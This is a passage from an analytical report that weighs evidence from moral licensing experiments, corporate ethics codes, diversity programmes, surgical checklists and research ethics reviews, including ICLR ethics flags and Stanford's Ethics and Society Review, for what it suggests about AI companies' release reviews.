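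If this finding holds up, the effect of a penalty depends on who works at the company. A small fine might lead staff who would otherwise cut corners to behave better, and staff who were careful out of principle to behave worse. But the finding comes from part of the sample, and such results are more likely to be flukes than results for the whole sample, so it needs to be replicated.

These experiments also differ a good deal from an ethics review. They tested fines, which most checklists and advisory boards don't impose, so they offer little guidance on whether filling in a form with no penalty attached makes ethical concerns fade. The evidence is thin even for penalties at work. *The Effects of Investigative Sanctioning Systems on Wrongdoing, Reporting, and Helping*, a study of how organisations detect and punish misconduct, describes knowledge of such systems' overall effectiveness as limited.

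### Hiring decisions and moral credentials

The theory of moral licensing instead predicts that people may recognize that a decision raises an ethical question, but feel that their past good conduct gives them some leeway to act less ethically.

Psychologists distinguish two versions of moral licensing. With moral credits, good deeds build up a balance, as in a bank account, and bad deeds draw it down. People still see the bad deed as bad, but they feel entitled to do it. With moral credentials, a good deed changes how the next act looks. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, give the example of restaurants with a dress code, which were more likely to turn away a badly dressed Black couple if they had already turned away a white couple for the same reason. The earlier refusal made it look as if the restaurant was applying the rule even-handedly.

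A release review could provide either a moral credit or a moral credential. A team that accepted an expensive filter in March might feel it had earned an easier time in June, which would be a credit. Or it might treat the filter as proof that it takes safety seriously, so that skipping a test in June looks like sound judgement, which would be a credential.

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the pioneering experiments on credentials in 2001. In one of them, participants said whether they agreed with statements about women, which were blatantly sexist for some participants and milder for others. Everyone then read about a tough sales job in the building trade and said whether it suited men or women better. Men who had the chance to reject the blatantly sexist statements were much more willing to say that the job suited men than those who saw the milder ones. The effect size was 0.87 among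 men and 0.10 among women.

In the other experiment, Princeton students chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The clearly best applicant was a white woman, a Black man or a white man, depending on the group. The students then considered a second job in a workplace where a woman or a Black person might face hostility, and said whether it suited one sex or one ethnicity better. Students whose best applicant had been a woman or a Black man expressed a stronger preference for men or for white people in the second job (*d* = 0.44).

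The study had few participants, and the 95% confidence interval around that figure ran from 0.09 to 0.79. A later collaboration between many laboratories repeated the experiment with the sexist statements and found an effect of 0.14. Xiao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the job applicants. They registered their plan in advance and recruited enough people online to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25. After exclusions, 932 participants remained.

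| | Effect of having a credential (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Original experiment, both scenarios together | 0.44 |
| Replication, preference for white applicants | 0.08 |
| Replication, preference for men | −0.38 |

The effect was close to zero for ethnicity. For sex, it was the opposite of what moral licensing predicts. Participants who had been given an outstanding female applicant were less inclined afterwards to say that the second job suited men, as if one fair decision had encouraged another.

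Participants without a credential expressed stronger preferences for men and for white people than participants in the original study had, so the results probably don't reflect a decline in Americans' prejudice since 2001 that left nothing for a credential to license. The move from a laboratory to the internet is a more likely explanation, because people at home may worry less about how they look to others. Xiao and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the results, which showed no effect in one scenario and a reversed effect in the other. A setting that only eliminated the effect would not obviously produce that pattern. They also suggest that the experiment may never have given participants a credential, because choosing the best applicant may not make people feel that they have proved anything about themselves.

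That problem also applies to companies. If every team must go through a release review, passing one is little evidence of a team's character. A voluntary act, such as asking for a test that nobody required, seems more likely to lead to moral licensing.

### When somebody is watching

Replications of other licensing experiments have failed too. People who wrote flattering things about themselves did not give less to charity afterwards, and people who had used environmentally friendly products did not cheat more. Some studies do find an effect, and *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examines how they differ from those that don't.

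Their meta-analysis statistically pools the results of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. In each experiment, one group did, recalled, imagined or promised something good, and a comparison group did not. Everyone then had a chance to behave well or badly. A positive *g* means the first group behaved worse than the comparison group.

The uncorrected average was *g* = 0.21, a small licensing effect. Much of it reflected selective publication, since published results averaged 0.26 and unpublished ones 0.02. Correcting for publication bias reduced the overall effect to roughly zero or slightly below.

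The researchers had predicted that licensing would depend on whether other people could see what participants did, so two assistants sorted the experiments by visibility. Participants alone in a room or online counted as unobserved. Those who shared a classroom or laboratory with others but were not directly watched went into a middle group. Those who gave their answers directly to an experimenter, or knew that someone would see them, counted as observed.

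| Visibility | Results pooled | Participants | *g* before correction | *g* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others present | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Observed | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

One way to read *g* = 0.51 is to pick at random one person who has done a good deed and one who has not. If behaviour in both groups follows a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that the first person behaves worse is

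Φ(*g* ÷ √2) = Φ(0.36) ≈ 64%

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. With no effect the chance would be 50%. So in 100 such pairs, the person with the good deed would behave worse in about 64 instead of 50. Most people would call that a noticeable difference, though it leaves 36 pairs in which that person behaves better.

The data from observed participants were about nine times as likely if licensing exists as if it does not. For unobserved participants, the result was reversed, by about the same ratio. Rotella and colleagues describe both results as moderate evidence.

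One explanation for moral licensing is that gaining a good reputation takes more effort than keeping one, so people who have just shown others that they are decent can relax a little without losing it. This would also help explain why licensing faded as psychologists moved their experiments online. The prediction covers small lapses, not serious offenses such as car theft.

The weak point is the small observed group, which includes only 546 of the 21,770 participants. The interval around 0.51 runs from 0.00 to 0.79, or from 50% to 71% in terms of random pairs. Under other reasonable starting assumptions, the estimate fell to between 0.22 and 0.47, and in one of six such checks the evidence no longer favoured an effect. Experiments were also not randomly assigned to the observed group, so its 11 results may have something else in common. The difference remained when the researchers accounted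 for where each study took place and whether a journal had published it. A better test would be one large experiment that randomly selects which participants have their choices seen by others.

### What this could mean for a release review

Colleagues attend company review meetings, managers read the results, and the public may see a system card. Licensing appeared in experiments under roughly these conditions, with other people observing, so the failed online replications are not enough reason to dismiss the risk.

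Moral licensing also may not apply to ethics reviews. In the experiments, the same person did something good and then faced another choice, but at a company the safety staff may do the good deed while the product team makes the next decision. Rotella and colleagues excluded studies in which people felt licensed by someone else's good behaviour, so their figure does not cover that case. The participants and observers in the studies they included were also mostly strangers, whereas colleagues have often known each other for years and can remember what a team did last time.

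The audience also matters, because people may have to earn their reputation again in front of new observers. Rotella and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to keep the same observers for both choices. A team that impressed the release committee might cut corners in front of that committee at the next launch, but the theory gives much less reason to expect this in private, when an engineer adjusts a filter that nobody else will inspect. If the team did cut corners secretly after a review, that would need another explanation, such as deadline pressure or ethical fading.

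In five of the pooled results, people only stated that they intended to do something good, and the average effect was 0.53. This is weak evidence because it comes from 553 people and isn't corrected for publication bias. But AI developers publish many promises of this kind, so it raises the question of whether announcing a future safeguard in a safety framework makes staff less careful until the safeguard is in place.

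No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI release review licenses worse conduct. Such a study would need to follow teams through two decisions. In the first, researchers could randomly assign teams to three groups. One would go through a review and hear its good result announced in front of colleagues, another would go through the same review but get the result privately, and the third would do an unrelated task. Some weeks later, every team would face a new decision in which the more ethical choice required a real sacrifice, such as whether to report a flaw only it had noticed, or whether to spend three more days on testing.

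The researchers would measure how many hours the teams tested, whether they disclosed the flaw and which safeguards they asked for. Raters who did not know each team's group could place each result on the outcome scale. If licensing occurs, the teams with public praise should do worse than the teams with private praise, especially when the same colleagues are watching again. To check for fading, the researchers could ask each team to describe the second decision in its own words before making it. Teams affected by fading would mention schedules and compliance but not the people who might get hurt, whether or not anyone had praised them.

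Finding enough teams would be difficult. By a rough calculation, a study would need about 60 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.51, and about 325 in each group for an effect size of 0.22. No developer makes that many major releases. Researchers would have to study smaller decisions, such as changes to individual features, or run a realistic exercise with professional staff from many companies.

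## Surveys and meta-analyses of corporate codes and compliance programmes

The experiments on codes lasted minutes, and participants' jobs were not at stake. Ordinary companies have had codes of ethics for decades, so researchers can also study whether their staff behave better. Staff at companies with a code report somewhat less misconduct on average. But much of the difference seems to depend on how managers treat the code, and some of it probably reflects the kind of company that adopts one. The best long-run evidence comes from corporate diversity programmes, where making somebody responsible for results worked better than training managers.

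### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

Kaptein and Schwartz (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, collected 79 empirical studies. In 35% of them, researchers concluded that codes work. Another 16% reported a weak positive relationship, 33% no significant relationship and 14% mixed results. One study suggested that codes do harm.

The researchers often studied different things. Some asked whether codes reduce fraud or child labour, others whether codes improve a company's reputation. Some counted only specific rules as a code, while others included statements of values. Their samples ranged from one company to 650, and from 17 questionnaires to 10,000.

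The results also depended on the method. About 61% of the studies relied on people's impressions of what happens in practice, and the results were especially favourable when people judged their own company's code. In a 1980 survey, for example, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with theirs. Studies of students gave more negative results, perhaps because many tested choices made immediately after reading a code, as the ACM experiment did.

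Only four of the 79 studies used reasonably objective records. One of them, Mathews (1987), compared the codes of 485 American manufacturers with the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980. Companies with codes did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such records could still hide a real benefit, since a company may write a code because it expects legal trouble, or regulators may find it easier to pursue a company that has put its rules in writing.

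Damage to company vehicles at Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands fell by 25% in the six months after the airport introduced a code. This figure measures behaviour rather than opinion, but a before-and-after comparison at one airport can't rule out other causes, such as better weather or new drivers.

Counting positive and negative studies can also mislead. Suppose codes have the same small benefit everywhere, but a typical study is so small that it has only a one-in-three chance of detecting that benefit. About a third of the studies would then show a benefit and the rest would show none, much as in the real literature. A meta-analysis avoids this problem, though it can't correct for studies that measured the wrong thing.

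### A typical survey

Somers (2001), in *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, surveyed 613 management accountants in the United States. Those whose company had a code perceived less wrongdoing there but were no more inclined to report what they did see. Codes from professional bodies made no difference to perceived wrongdoing or to the inclination to report it, which fits the disappointing result for the ACM code.

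Somers found no sign that a code makes staff more likely to report problems. This matters for an ethics review because reviewers often depend on staff to tell them about problems. A code that makes mistakes rarer is useful, but when a safety test does use the wrong version of a model, an engineer who notices still has to speak up.

The lower level of perceived wrongdoing has several possible explanations. The code may have improved conduct. Companies that were already careful may also have been more likely to write one, which would fit Somers's finding that companies with codes cared about more than financial performance. Or the code may have reassured accountants that the company was honest, so that they noticed less. It could also have had the opposite effect, by teaching them to recognise offences they would once have overlooked, which would make the company look worse than it was. A single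 survey can't separate these effects.

### Existence and enforcement

Two meta-analyses of studies like this one appear to disagree about the effect of codes. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, Schell-Busey's 2009 doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, found that codes had a positive and statistically significant effect on ethical decision-making and behaviour, as did supporting measures such as enforcement and backing from top management. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño found that enforcing a code was associated with fewer unethical choices, but that the mere existence of a code had no detectable effect.

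The two results are compatible. Imagine three groups of companies:

| | Incidents of misconduct per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|
| No code | 20 |
| Code that nobody enforces | 20 |
| Code that managers enforce | 12 |

Suppose companies average 20 incidents if they have no code or don't enforce the one they have, and 12 if they enforce it. If half the companies with codes enforce them, companies with codes average 16 incidents. A researcher who compares companies with and without codes would correctly find four fewer incidents on average and conclude that codes work, while one who also accounts for enforcement would correctly find that unenforced codes make no difference.

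The two analyses also used different outcomes. Kish-Gephart and colleagues examined unethical choices, meaning what people did or intended to do. Schell-Busey also included ethical judgements, such as whether a person considers bribery wrong. A little over half of the 31 studies she used to test codes measured only judgements or intentions. A code could easily change what people say about bribery without changing whether they pay bribes.

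Schell-Busey searched thoroughly, starting with more than 86,000 database hits and ending with 36 studies, five of which she used only to examine top management. But she found little usable unpublished work beyond a few dissertations, so publication bias may have inflated the averages. She also dropped a study with data on companies' actual violations, because the others had asked individuals about their company's behaviour and the two kinds of data should not be mixed. This was statistically sound, but it made her "company behaviour" results more dependent on people's impressions.

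She later co-wrote *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), which uses data on corporate crime to argue that pooling studies is problematic when the concepts are ambiguous. The two teams' agreement on enforcement is also weaker support than it looks, because they drew on some of the same studies.

### What managers do with the code

In one large survey, the effect of a code shrank as the analysis included other factors. In *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, Kaptein (2009) analysed questionnaires from 2,390 people at American organisations with more than 200 employees. Respondents rated how often in the past year they had seen or had first-hand knowledge of various kinds of misconduct, such as making false promises to customers or trading shares on inside information.

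Kaptein then estimated how strongly having a code predicted misconduct, adding other features of the code in steps. A negative estimate means less misconduct where there was a code. The estimates are in standard deviations, so −0.142 is a small relationship.

| What the analysis took into account | Coefficient for having a code |
|---|---|
| Only the respondent's age, sex, location and position | −0.142 |
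| Also how often the company communicated the code | −0.106 |
| Also how clear and useful that communication was | −0.014 |
| Also how many issues the code covered | 0.001 |
| Also how senior and local managers behaved | 0.051 |

Having a code predicted almost nothing once the analysis included the quality of communication, as one would expect if a code matters only through what people do with it. The strongest predictor of observed misconduct was the conduct of local managers (correlation −0.52). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so local managers' conduct accounted for about 27% of the variation in misconduct, and the existence of a code for about 2%.

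The slightly positive number in the last row is weak evidence that codes make people behave worse, because the reported method and sample sizes seem inconsistent. Kaptein reports excluding people without a code from the analysis of the other factors, which should have left nobody to compare with the people who had one. Yet about 2,195 respondents remained in the regressions at every step.

The figure for local managers has a more basic problem, because a manager's own misconduct can affect both the manager's rating and the amount of misconduct reported. Respondents rated whether their managers were good role models and would never authorise unethical conduct to meet business goals. Someone who had watched a manager lie to a customer would give that manager a low rating and also report the lie as misconduct. The two answers would then be strongly correlated even if managers had no influence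 on anyone else's behaviour. Better evidence would come from asking staff about their managers and checking the answers against complaints or audits.

Other studies also suggest that codes need support. According to Kaptein and Schwartz, a 1994 survey found that employees had a worse view of ethics in their workplace where the company had only a code, and a better one where it also had ethics training and an ethics office. A code without support may make people cynical, because they can see how far practice falls short of it.

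Research on deterring corporate crime has produced similar findings. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies of laws, punishments, regulatory policies and combinations of these. Only the combinations consistently reduced offending. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy deterred companies, and its results varied with the type of study.

A code of ethics on an AI company's website gives outsiders only weak evidence of how the company makes decisions. They would learn more from finding out what happened to the last manager who broke it.

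### Well-written codes

Codes may look weak because studies group good ones with bad ones. *Corporate Codes of Conduct* (Erwin, 2011) used the Ethisphere Institute's ratings of the codes of 392 international companies in 15 industries, based on eight criteria. Companies with high-quality codes appeared significantly more often in rankings of the best companies for sustainability, corporate citizenship, ethical practice and public perception.

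However, a place in such a ranking is weak evidence that a code changed any decisions. Companies with large legal and communications departments can both write good codes and present themselves well to the people who compile rankings. If the compilers give credit for good written policies, the code itself helps the company rank well, regardless of what its staff do.

*Quality matters* (2025), by the Institute of Business Ethics, compared the scores of 105 companies' ethics codes with the companies' ratings on Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. The institute, which advises British companies on codes, had already scored the public codes of companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large firms on the London stock market. Only 189 of the 350 had a public code, and 108 of those scored above 7 out of 10.

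Companies with better codes had higher overall satisfaction and better ratings for culture, senior management, diversity and pay, but not for career opportunities or work-life balance. The link with pay casts doubt on whether the codes caused these differences, because a clearer code of ethics doesn't raise salaries. A more likely explanation is that profitable, well-run companies tend to pay well and write good codes. The Institute of Business Ethics itself says the analysis cannot establish causes.

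It also reports no evidence that merely having a code is associated with higher ratings. But by its own description, the analysis included only companies with a public code, so it is unclear which companies without one served as the comparison. High employee ratings also don't necessarily indicate ethical conduct, since employees might give five stars to a company that treats them generously but sells a dangerous product.

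### Training compared with assigned responsibility

The studies above mostly compare different companies at one point in time. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) instead followed 708 private American workplaces for up to 32 years, between 1971 and 2002, to find out which corporate programmes bring more women and Black people into management. These programmes are not ethics reviews, but the companies faced a similar problem, since they had announced a goal and their managers were busy with other things.

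The researchers measured the outcome using the annual reports on the race and sex of staff that employers had to send the government, so it did not depend on anyone's opinion of the programme. They combined these reports with interviews about when each workplace had started each programme, and checked whether the make-up of its management changed afterwards. They compared each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences in companies' commitment to diversity could not distort the results.

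They measured changes in the odds that a manager belonged to a particular group, calculated as the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
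| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |

The programmes in the top three rows had the broadest benefits. They make a person or group responsible for progress. A government order on affirmative action plans, for instance, required federal contractors to put in charge a staff member with authority, resources and access to top management. Training by itself did not clearly help any of the three groups, though more than a third of the workplaces had adopted it by 2002.

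The last row is more surprising, because rating managers on diversity also holds them accountable, and accountability can reduce bias in laboratory experiments. In these workplaces, though, making every manager slightly accountable did less than assigning someone to pursue the goal. Kalev and colleagues attribute this to decoupling, in which managers with production targets to meet tend to put aside a shared goal that is no one's main responsibility. Training and ratings worked somewhat better for white women in workplaces that had also assigned responsibility for diversity.

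The absolute changes were smaller than the percentages suggest. In the average workplace that set up a committee, Black women's estimated share of management rose from 1.4% to 1.8%. Personnel managers interviewed for the study also relied partly on memory for when programmes had begun, although the results held when the researchers used only data from 1990 onwards.

A more serious worry is that something else changed at the same time. A new chief executive might create a committee and also push managers to promote more women, and the committee would get credit for the effect of both. The researchers checked for earlier events that could have prompted both changes. They also repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted each programme at some point. The results were similar. These checks make the finding more convincing than a comparison of companies with and without codes, but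 they can't replace random assignment.

In the same data, workplaces that signed a government contract became subject to affirmative action rules, but signing did not by itself increase diversity in management. When government officials reviewed a workplace's compliance, the odds for white women and Black men in management each rose by about 8%. This difference resembles the one between having a code and enforcing it.

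Committees produced the largest gains for women, and they spread responsibility across several departments, so the evidence does not specifically support putting one named executive in charge of safety at an AI company. The researchers recorded only whether each structure existed, not whether its members could block a decision, so they could not compare binding authority with advice.

Diversity in management is also easier to track than safety. A committee can count promotions every year and notice when a department falls behind, but a release review may handle only a few major launches, with no agreed measure of whether it went well. The developer of Larch could copy the regular tracking by giving someone the ongoing job of listing every safeguard the company has promised, with its due date, and telling management which ones are late. Based on the evidence from these workplaces, that seems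 a better use of money than another training course for the engineers.

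## Field studies of checklists and review boards in medicine and research

Hospitals record deaths and infections, so researchers can check whether a checklist helped patients. The results vary widely. Deaths nearly halved when eight hospitals adopted a surgical checklist, but hardly changed when hospitals across a Canadian province adopted one. Nobody has counted harms this way for AI, but researchers have tracked what happened to AI papers that reviewers flagged for ethical problems. Most authors left the work itself unchanged once those reviewers had no further say over the paper.

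### Eight hospitals and a province

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items check facts, such as whether this is the right patient and whether the sponge count is complete. Others get people talking, such as those that have everyone give their name and role or have the surgeon describe what might go wrong.

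In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to rural Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterward.

Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared three months before the checklist with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations.

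| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Both falls in the first study were statistically significant, but those in Ontario were not. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% drop in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which rules out a halving but not a modest benefit. If the drop of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would easily justify the short conversation the checklist requires.

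The two groups of patients also differed. About 61% of the Ontario patients had outpatient surgery, which is rarely fatal. The first study's survival gains came mostly from poorer hospitals. In its four high-income hospitals, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The Ontario result looks less surprising when compared with those four hospitals than with all eight.

### Why the results differ

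One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist officially but not in practice. By their own reports, they used it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* covered a sceptical editorial by Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health. When a Dutch hospital made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* contrasts Ontario's rapid rollout with a sustained effort across South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22%.

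The Dutch patients whose teams completed the whole checklist were much less likely to die than patients treated before it was introduced. Those whose teams completed part of it, or none, did no better than those earlier patients. Urbach and colleagues point out that selection probably explains much of this pattern, so it doesn't prove that the checklist works when people use it properly. A team trying to save a bleeding patient may skip the checklist, and that patient was more likely to die anyway.

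There is some evidence against the explanation that hospitals adopted the checklist only on paper. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 used a special programme or training to introduce it. Urbach and colleagues also reasoned that early adopters were probably keener on the checklist, yet those hospitals did no better than late adopters. Another problem is that no result could count against the checklist if good results are taken as proof that it works and bad ones as proof that staff didn't really use it. Testing the explanation requires measuring how teams use the checklist without looking at how their patients fare.

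The original study may also have overstated the benefit. Its hospitals had agreed to take part, each had a local project leader, and the researchers told those leaders which weaknesses they had found in the first round of data. People often work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not a data collector was in the room, which is some evidence against this effect, but staff knew about the study either way. The researchers also argue that surgery doesn't normally improve this much in under a year.

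Publication bias could add to the problem. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. The three would have had much less reason to publish their results than the six.

The before-and-after comparison in Ontario has the same weakness, since other things may have changed there too. But surgery tends to get safer over time, which would have made the checklist look more effective than it was. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a Scottish study found that deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms, while patients who did not have surgery saw no such improvement. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the checklist.

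A third explanation is that the conversation a checklist prompts matters more than the items on it. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before the study, and the checklist required them. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps. At one hospital, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, evidently because the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell sharply. At another, a high-income hospital, staff carried out all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something other than those six steps must explain that drop, and it could have been the briefings, the feeling of being studied, or luck.

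Urbach and colleagues note that most other studies that found large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive team training, which Ontario did not require, or used a much longer list that covered the whole hospital stay.

We can't tell from the figures how much each explanation contributes. Doctors who had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada objected in Longwoods to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions, and worried that the study would do patients a disservice. But they had a stake in the checklist's success, and a study of nearly every surgical hospital in a province is a better guide to what a mandate achieves than a study of eight pilot sites. It is much easier for a ministry to make hospitals complete a form than to make surgeons listen to nurses.

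### Permission to stop a doctor

Intensive-care patients often have a catheter, a thin tube, in a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can get into the blood along it. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, studied 103 intensive-care units, nearly all in Michigan, that tried to prevent these infections. Staff had to wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin where possible and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. The units used a checklist to make sure they followed these rules. If a doctor skipped a step, a colleague stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency.

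The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 over the next year and a half. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated the reduction at 66%. A follow-up study that AHRQ PSNet summarises found that the lower rates lasted another 18 months.

It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the power to stop a procedure, which is a small-scale form of binding authority. The units adopted many measures at once, and Pronovost and colleagues did not test them separately or observe how often anybody stopped a colleague. Some of the benefit may have come from supplying chlorhexidine, the antiseptic staff needed to follow the rule. When the project began, 19% of the hospitals included it in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives, and six weeks later 84% of the hospitals stocked it.

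England's health service copied the programme in more than 200 units between 2009 and 2011. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports a 60% fall in infections. The units joined in stages, so researchers could compare those already in the programme with those still waiting, and infections fell just as fast in the waiting units. With only a before-and-after comparison, researchers would have credited the programme with a decline that was happening anyway.

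Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, observed English units for about 910 hours. Of the 17 participating units they visited, 11 changed little, five strengthened what they were already doing and one transformed its practice. Only eight of the 17 had understood that somebody should go through the checklist during the procedure, and only two consistently did so. Others treated it as a form to fill in afterwards. One junior doctor described inserting catheters with only a pair of gloves, because a senior doctor did it that way and would not allow anything else.

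The transformed unit had discovered that its infection rate was far worse than anyone had thought. Some other units that found high rates decided that the data must be wrong. In the transformed unit, a senior doctor had nurses watch each insertion and encouraged them to interrupt if they saw a mistake, even by a senior doctor. Many units had similar written rules, but the difference in this one was that junior staff could object to senior staff and expect support.

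One unit is only an anecdote. The weak English result doesn't show that the Michigan programme was useless, because English hospitals had followed similar rules since 2007 and started with much lower infection rates, which left less to gain. Dixon-Woods and colleagues also cite a randomised trial outside Michigan in which hospitals assigned to the programme improved faster than the background trend. The package as a whole probably works where it is new, but nobody has isolated the effect of letting a colleague stop the procedure.

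### What authors of flagged AI papers changed

Peer reviewers at AI conferences can flag a paper for ethical problems, such as data that people never agreed to share or a tool that would be easy to misuse. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (September 2026), Kento Nishi and colleagues tracked what authors did after their papers were flagged. They used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, because it publishes rejected papers and their reviews.

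The researchers began with 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later public versions of these, checked the likely matches by hand and identified 446 resubmissions. For each one, they located the reviewer's concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and recorded what had changed.

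| Change related to the flagged concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures, methods or both | 76 | 17% |

A wording change might be a new paragraph about limitations or a more modest claim. For the 76 papers in the last row, researchers changed the work itself. For example, they removed details that identified people, obtained consent, restricted access to the data or added a safety evaluation. Most of these changes would count as an added safeguard on the outcome scale.

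The researchers attribute the low figure mainly to timing and leverage. Review comes so late that a real change means redoing months of work. Authors have a reason to be agreeable while reviewers can still raise their scores. In 25 cases that the researchers read closely, authors often answered ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions that were missing from the next version. After a rejection, the reviewers have no more influence, and the next conference's reviewers may never hear about the flag. They may also miss the problem themselves, since in most of the 25 cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised it.

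The ethics flag also seems to have had little effect on the verdict. In at least one case, the reviewer who raised the ethical concern gave the paper a 6, higher than the 4 or 5 given by the reviewers who had no such concern. An author who wanted a better result next time had more reason to address the technical complaints than the ethical one.

Interviews support this account only weakly, because just three of the 25 authors the researchers invited took part, and people who agree to discuss their rejected papers may not be typical. One said that peer review was "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. The third accepted several criticisms as fair and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling, but still thought of review as an editorial process.

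The 17% could understate the flags' influence, because the study could not count authors who cancelled a project over a flag. The researchers found no confirmed resubmission for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers. Some of those authors will have given up for technical reasons, and others will have published somewhere the search missed. But if flags led authors to cancel just 5% of the 1,411 projects, or about 71, then the flags would have changed 147 projects out of 517, or 28%.

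It could also be too high. Authors may have changed their methods because a technical reviewer complained or because the project had moved on. The study had no comparison group of unflagged papers, so we don't know how often authors add a safety evaluation or restrict their data without prompting. It also left out the flagged papers that ICLR accepted, where reviewers could insist on changes until the end.

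Some of the 217 unchanged papers may not have needed to change, since reviewers can be wrong. But about half of the authors did not add even a sentence on the problem, which would have taken almost no effort. To keep pressure on authors, Nishi and colleagues propose requiring them to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit, and to say whether they changed the research or disputed the concern.

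### Holding the money until the review is done

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place before research begins. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year. Applicants to one of the university's large AI grant programmes had to write a statement on how their project might harm society and what the team would do about it. At least two academics from different fields read each statement. The programme did not release the money until the review was complete.

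The panel reviewed 41 proposals and requested responses to its concerns about 16 of them, including all six large grants. It eventually supported every proposal. That record alone doesn't rule out automatic approval, so the individual cases are more informative.

In one case, a team wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. It also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on those who were easiest to keep and neglect those likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the tutors on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room, and to test them with diverse groups of students. The first commitment is a real design constraint, provided the team stuck to it.

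Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which employers could use to spy on staff. The panel asked for specific design features to address this. After a discussion, the researchers explained how they would protect the data, but not what they would do early on about the risk of commercial misuse. They then promised to explain the privacy features in all their papers, and the panel accepted. This looks more like a change in wording than a safeguard, even though the panel controlled the funding.

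In a survey of the lead researchers on the 35 smaller grants, 58% of those who replied said the review had influenced their project's design. All the respondents were willing to go through it again. The 58% isn't comparable to ICLR's 17%, because the Stanford researchers were describing their own projects and "influenced" is a vague term, while Nishi and colleagues looked for visible changes to the relevant work. A third of the Stanford projects didn't reply, and if the review influenced none of those, the share falls to about 38%. Bernstein and colleagues add that they didn't measure participants' attitudes beforehand, and that a few participants had chosen this grant because of the review.

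The process still addresses two of the weaknesses at ICLR. The review happens before researchers collect any data, and a researcher who wants the grant can't simply take the same proposal to another panel that doesn't know about the objection. In early statements, researchers tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the panel began to require a specific plan for reducing it.

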